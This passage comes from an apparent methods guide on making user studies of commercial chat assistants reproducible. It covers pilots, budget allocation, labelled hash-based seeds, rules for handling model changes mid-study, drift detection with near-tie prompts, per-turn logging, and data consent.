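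A conference could test directly whether checklists make studies easier to rerun by requiring one from a randomly chosen half of its authors and having a separate team try to run the studies. The audit team was able to run 7% of the papers that used OpenAI's models. Detecting an increase from 7% to 20% with 80% power would take about 110 papers in each group. ICSE had 78 relevant papers in 2024, so two or three large conferences could run the test together. Model fees would be modest, and the work would mainly take researchers' time.

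Critics object that checklists add work and encourage people to tick boxes without thinking. Feuerriegel and colleagues halved their list partly because their own panel raised this objection. They reply that authors often omit even basic details, which the audit confirms. Completing a 14-item form also takes little time compared with running a study of 968 people. The objection is stronger against the trial guidelines, whose authors reject a lighter version because strength in one part of a study can't offset a weakness in another. Small teams may respond by ignoring the guidelines.

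Even complete reporting doesn't give readers access to the model. If Kumar and colleagues had named the exact version of GPT-4o, another team could use it only while OpenAI offered it. Baltes and colleagues recommend recording system fingerprints, but users who see that a fingerprint has changed can't request the old configuration. These details still help readers decide whether two studies used the same system and why their results might differ.

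Baltes and colleagues therefore also recommend testing an open-weight model alongside the commercial one, so that others can rerun at least part of the study. About half of the 85 papers in the audit had no such comparison. Adding an open-weight model takes little extra work when a model attempts fixed tasks, but in a study with people it means recruiting more participants or giving each of them more to do.

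## A protocol for planning, seeding and archiving a study

Missing files and unnamed model versions caused many of the problems in the audit of published studies. Both are easy to prevent at the start but often can't be fixed later. Suppose the team behind the invented study hasn't begun yet and has $8,640 for its work with participants. It wants to know how much better people plan with B than with A, and it expects the providers to retire both models eventually.

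The team first decides what others should be able to repeat. For the conversations with people, others should be able to recompute the results from stored data and replicate the study with new participants. They could also rerun the simulated conversations if the models still exist. The team therefore chooses open-weight models for the simulated user and the grader and keeps a copy of the weights, which it can't do for A and B.

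### A pilot and a budget

Before recruiting anyone, the team writes 15 pairs of tasks and tries them on simulated users. Each of ten personas does one task from every pair with A and the other with B, then repeats the whole set. This takes 600 conversations and costs about $60. Repeating the set lets the team separate the sampling component of the variance from the participant-by-task component.

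*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) recommends a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources. A source is something several problems share, such as a template. In tests on maths problems, pilots with 15 to 24 sources usually predicted the spread of later results with an error between −12% and +16%, and smaller pilots did much worse. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.6 points when every problem had its own source, but 9.1 points when ten sources supplied ten problems each. Changing only the city in a weekend plan would add little, so the team also varies the travellers, the purpose and the constraints.

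The maths pilot took 2,560 model calls, while one full evaluation took 1,600, so the pilot was worthwhile only for researchers who could reuse its estimates. Here a $60 pilot guides a much larger expense. But simulated users may vary less than people, as the simulated patients in the medical trial did, in which case the pilot would understate the participant component of the variance. Six people also try out the procedure, which can show that an instruction is unclear or a session too long, but six are too few to estimate a variance.

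Suppose that the pilot gives the variance components used earlier. Recruiting and training a participant costs $72, each conversation costs $6, and writing and testing a pair of tasks costs $144. The best number of pairs per person is then

√[(0.24 / 0.04) × (72 / 12)] = 6

The 0.24 is the sum of the participant-by-task and sampling components, and the 0.04 is the participant component. The $12 is the cost of giving a participant one more pair. If recruiting were cheaper, having more people do fewer tasks each would be better.

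If each participant does six pairs of tasks, a participant costs $144, the same as a new pair. The budget therefore pays for any combination of participants and task pairs that adds up to 60.

| Plan | Participants | Task pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study ($3,744) | 20 | 6 | 0.086 |
| All extra money on people | 54 | 6 | 0.069 |
| All extra money on tasks | 20 | 40 | 0.067 |
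| Extra money on both | 40 | 20 | 0.055 |

In the last plan, 12 people do each pair, and the variance formula gives 0.04/40 + 0.02/20 + 0.24/240 = 0.003. The study can reliably detect differences as small as 15 percentage points, rather than 24. The plan spends no money on repeat attempts by the same person, because people remember their first attempt.

The team shouldn't fit its plan too closely to the pilot. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a result by Cai and Rafi that noise in a small pilot can make a tuned allocation less efficient than a balanced one. In the example, 30 people and 30 pairs would give a standard error of 0.058, so the exact ratio hardly matters. A very lopsided plan is riskier because, if the task component is really twice as large as estimated, the standard error rises to 0.090 with 54 people and six pairs, but only to 0.063 with 20 pairs. Messing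 likewise recommends using such projections as a diagnostic tool, not a mechanical rule.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) warns that a small pilot may also overstate how well a model's grades predict human ones, leading researchers to plan too few human reviews. The team therefore uses the low end of the estimated agreement to decide how many plans people will grade.

### Deciding in advance what to do if a model changes

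The team registers its main outcome, exclusions and analysis on a public site before the first session. Facchini instead kept the plan for the October 2026 tests as a dated local file and published it later with an amendment. A local file is better than no plan, but readers have to trust its date.

The registration also contains rules for changes to the assistants:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
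| A provider announces a retirement or redirection | Move the remaining sessions forward |
| The model name returned with the replies changes | Stop. If at least 30 people have finished, use their data for the main result; otherwise start again |
| Test prompts reveal a change, but the name stays the same | Finish the study, then report the periods before and after both separately and together |
| One assistant is unavailable | Postpone whole sessions, so that nobody uses only the other one |

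The threshold of 30 is a compromise. With 30 people the standard error is still about 0.061, and starting again would cost thousands of dollars. Whoever applies the rules shouldn't know which assistant is ahead, because that knowledge could influence a decision to stop.

Changing the settings until a model behaves as before is not a good remedy. When one model's reasoning changed between June and August, Huang found that the maximum effort setting restored about 80% of the earlier amount of reasoning. But at that setting the model reasoned on every call instead of 59% of them, so Huang treats the restored version as a new condition.

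### Seeds that don't depend on the order of events

The study uses random numbers to assign tasks, choose personas, sample words and resample data in the analysis. Each use has its own stream, so adding a persona can't change which participant gets which task.

The team computes every seed by applying a hash function, such as SHA-256, to one master seed and a label, as in the earlier remedy for the simulated epidemic. A hash function turns the same text into the same number every time, and a small change in the text gives a completely different number.

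```
function seed(stream, participant, task, repeat, detail):
    label = join(MASTER, stream, participant, task, repeat, detail)
    return SHA256(label) modulo 2^31

task_order = shuffle(tasks,    seed("assignment", p, 0, 0, ""))
persona    = choose(personas,  seed("persona", p, 0, 0, ""))
reply      = ask(assistant_A,  seed("sampling", p, t, r, "A, turn 2"))
interval   = resample(scores,  seed("analysis", 0, 0, 0, ""))
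```

The parts of each label are joined with a separator so that participant 1 with task 12 and participant 11 with task 2 get different labels. The persona's label leaves out the assistant, so assistants A and B talk to the same simulated person. The sampling label includes the assistant and the turn, and the simulated user's messages have their own labels. Python's built-in hash function is unsuitable because by default it gives different results for the same text each time the program starts.

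Labelled seeds avoid two problems that a global seed causes when calls run in parallel. If all calls share one generator, the numbers they get depend on the order in which they arrive. Suppose the generator's next two numbers are 0.72 and 0.31. In one run, persona 7's request arrives first and gets 0.72. In the next, the network delays that request, so persona 12 gets 0.72, and all later draws may be reassigned too. Retrying a failed call has the same effect if the retry uses an extra number. Giving each parallel process its own copy of the global seed is worse, because every process then produces the same sequence, and supposedly independent conversations share their random numbers.

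*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers document the assignment seed, the software and the person who did the randomization. But a recruiter who knows the seed can work out the next participant's assignment, so the team picks a long random master seed, registers only its hash, and publishes the seed itself after the last session. Anyone can then compare the seed with the hash to check that the team didn't choose it after seeing the results.

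In the simulated part, 40 personas each do six pairs of tasks in each of five repeats, which makes 2,400 conversations and costs about $230. Four models play ten personas each. The label includes the repeat number, so one master seed gives a separate set of random draws for each repeat.

The team reports all five repeats, not just the best. With a sampling component of 0.18, one repeat's estimate of B's lead typically differs by 2.7 points from the long-run average for these personas and tasks. The highest of five would exceed that average by about 3.2 points by chance, while the mean of all five would typically differ from it by only 1.2. Real systems can vary at least as much. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), changing the seed at a temperature of 0.6 reversed the outcome of 16 out of 100 coding tasks. If each reversal is equally likely to go either way, the total score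 typically changes by 4 points.

Some language-model services accept no seed, and those that do guarantee little reproducibility. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) created its three repeats by varying the prompt and the names of the simulated speakers rather than the seed. Differences between those repeats reflect the changed wording as well as chance, so researchers should record which method they used.

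### Running the sessions

The team requests both assistants by pinned identifiers and plans to finish within ten working days, since Paskov and colleagues note that longer studies run a greater risk of a model change. Every session includes A and B in random order, and the simulated conversations also run in random order. Facchini sent the six start-up pitches to each model in the same order, which made it impossible to separate the effect of a pitch from a change in the service during the run.

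The team also sends anchor prompts every day. Ordinary prompts, such as short planning questions, show whether answers have become better or worse, but detecting a small change takes hundreds of calls. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) planned a drift check on 100 consumer complaints and detected no drift. The original decisions on those complaints were just as inconclusive, so the check probably had too few cases to show whether the model had drifted.

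Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper warning sign that a model has changed. They use prompts for which two first words are nearly equally likely, so the model alternates between them even at temperature 0. A tiny change in the model is often enough to make it give the same word every time. To find such prompts, they sent very short random inputs three times each and kept those that produced different answers. For most services, this took fewer than 1,500 requests.

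They collected 50 reference answers to each of up to five such prompts, then asked for three more every day. In 23 days, 8 of 53 services changed persistently. One change matched a public notice that the host, Together AI, had redirected a Mistral model to a completely different one. Even hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 per service per year. The team had mostly selected cheap services, so the best-known assistants may not change at the same rate.

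The example study combines both kinds of prompt:

| When | What each assistant receives | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Two days before the first session | Five near-tie prompts, 50 times each; 100 ordinary prompts, five times each, spread over both days | Measure normal variation |
| Every study day | The near-tie prompts, three times each; 20 of the ordinary prompts, five times each | Give early warning |
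| After an alarm | The near-tie prompts again, then all 100 ordinary ones, five times each | Confirm the change and measure its effect |
| After the last session | All 100 ordinary prompts, five times each | Compare the end with the start |

A simple rule is to raise an alarm when all five near-tie prompts each give the same answer all three times on the same day. If the two words are equally likely and the answers are independent, a single prompt's three answers match a quarter of the time, and this happens for all five prompts with a probability of (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. For two assistants tested over ten days, the chance of any false alarm is about 2%.

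An alarm doesn't show that the change matters to participants, so the ordinary prompts follow. The method also needs a low temperature and a visible first word, which some reasoning models don't offer. If a service returns token probabilities, researchers can track those instead. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) could detect a single step of fine-tuning by averaging the log probabilities for one output token.

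Researchers also need to log the model name returned with every reply. In the study of group deliberation, the aliases deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner both returned the name deepseek-v4-flash and the same system fingerprint, so the researchers could report them as two settings of one model. Without the log, they might have presented the results as agreement between two models. But as Huang puts it, "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", so a matching name does not prove that the service is unchanged.

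The team also keeps failed and badly formatted replies. In Facchini's tests, 251 of 248,400 replies broke the required format. One model's failures were concentrated in certain founder profiles and hours, so deleting them would have biased its result. Facchini recovered all 251 with one fixed rule, which was possible only because the raw text had been saved.

### The record of a single turn

The table shows the complete record of one turn, with invented values.

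| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Format version | 1.0 | Tells programs how to read the record |
| Conversation and turn | c0213, turn 2 | Restores the order of messages |
| User | p07, human | Links a person's conversations without a name |
| Assistant, task and repeat | A, Lisbon, repeat 1 | Identifies the condition |
| Position in session | 4th of 12 | Allows a check for practice effects |
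| Sent and received | 17 Nov 2026, 10:42:08 and 10:42:11 UTC | Places the turn before or after a model change |
| Model requested | assistant-a-2026-09-01 | Shows what the researchers asked for |
| Model returned | assistant-a-2026-09-01 | Reveals an announced substitution |
| System fingerprint | fp_71c0 | Signals a new server configuration |
| Access route | Provider's own interface, EU region | Explains differences between routes |
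| Settings | Temperature 0.7, low reasoning effort, limit of 800 tokens, other defaults listed in settings.txt | Needed for a rerun |
| Seed and label | 1840027315; sampling, p07, Lisbon, 1, "A, turn 2" | Lets others recompute the seed |
| System prompt | system_a.txt, hash 9f2c… | Proves which text was in use |
| Message | "Is there a cheaper way from the airport?" | Source for new analyses |
| Reply | "Yes. The metro costs much less than a taxi." | Source for new grading |
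| Tokens | 412 in, 11 out, 0 for reasoning | Shows how much the model really reasoned |
| Status | Complete, no retries | Keeps failures visible |
| Program version | 4e1a… | Identifies the code that made the call |
| Sharing permission | Public after removal of personal details | Controls publication |

Grades go in a separate file, with the grader's model, prompt and settings, because others may want to grade the same conversation again.

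The record format has to be final before the pilot. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* describes records in four successive formats, the earliest of which lack the seed or temperature. The researchers also tried and failed twice to add a hash of their program to the records, so they computed it separately before each launch. If a field is missing, other documents may help. Facchini had no returned model names for 2025 but could compare token counts with three providers' bills, which matched to within a few percent.

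Current experiment software handles only part of this. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2025) describes an open-source chat window that researchers can place inside survey platforms such as Qualtrics, oTree and LimeSurvey. The chat window works with several commercial providers and with open-weight models, either on the researchers' own server or as a hosted service. In the paper's November 2026 comparison, four of the five other tools supported only OpenAI's models.

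Simple Chat stores timestamped messages, the system message, participant and conversation codes, and token use. The developers' list of stored data doesn't include a seed or the model name returned by the provider, so the example team would have to add both to the open-source version. The team also has to keep the model's name out of the chat's web address, where some setups put it, because participants could read it there.

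### Recomputing results after a model is retired

After the provider shuts down A, other researchers can still reproduce the published difference from the stored scores and code. With the transcripts, they can also apply different exclusion rules, have people or a newer model grade the plans, or compare the participants' messages with those of a simulated user. But they can't find out how A would have answered another question.

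The archive contains the prompts, the analysis code, the exact library versions and the open models' weights or hashes. Before publication, someone outside the team downloads it to a clean computer and tries to reproduce the main table. This test would expose missing files and faulty paths like those in the audit. *Principles and Guidelines* treats such a check as a separate level of openness, above sharing the files.

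The team can share only what participants have agreed to share. Participants may mention an illness or a friend's name while planning a trip, and Simple Chat stores every message exactly as typed. The provider also receives each message. Bermudez Schettino and colleagues offer a sample consent text that names the provider, states how long each party keeps the messages, and asks people not to enter identifying details. The team asks participants for separate consent to take part, to have their transcripts shared with other researchers, and to have them published.

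Suppose 34 of the 40 participants agree to have their transcripts published. The team publishes those transcripts and, if the consent form allows it, the scores of all 40 participants. Others can then recompute the main result in full and check whether the 34 differ from the rest. Baltes and colleagues require researchers to anonymize personal details and clearly mark the passages they have changed. Even then, a description of an unusual trip can identify someone, so some transcripts may need restricted access.

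Participants may also ask the team to delete their data. Simple Chat has no delete button and doesn't delete conversations automatically, so researchers must erase them from the database and its backups. The team can't recall copies that others have already downloaded, so the consent form gives a date after which full withdrawal is no longer possible. If someone withdraws after the team has computed its results, the team publishes a new dated version of the data with recalculated figures.

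### A version for a small budget

A team with about $900 could recruit 12 people, replace the training session with written instructions, and write 12 pairs of tasks itself. Each person would do six pairs. The team would leave out the simulated users and grade the plans itself without knowing which assistant helped. It would keep the pinned identifiers, the random order, the labelled seeds and the full record for every turn, because these cost almost nothing and cannot be added later. It would also keep the daily near-tie prompts, which are cheap.

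The savings leave several risks:

- The standard error is about 0.091, so the study can reliably detect only differences of 26 points or more. A smaller difference that reaches significance will probably be exaggerated.
- With 20 ordinary anchor prompts, sent five times each at the start and end, a change in an assistant's success rate has to be about 16 points for reliable detection.
- Without a pilot, the variance components are guesses, and the real standard error may be larger.
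- The same few people write the tasks and grade the plans, so any shared preference for one assistant's style remains in the result.

Using a chat assistant's free website would save a little more money but could make the study much harder to reproduce. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared Claude models through the web interface, which gave no fixed version identifiers and no control over settings. The researchers had to rely on the displayed model names and the time, and they generated every response by hand. Paid access through the provider's API should cost only a few dollars for 144 conversations, so even a small team should choose it if the research question allows.
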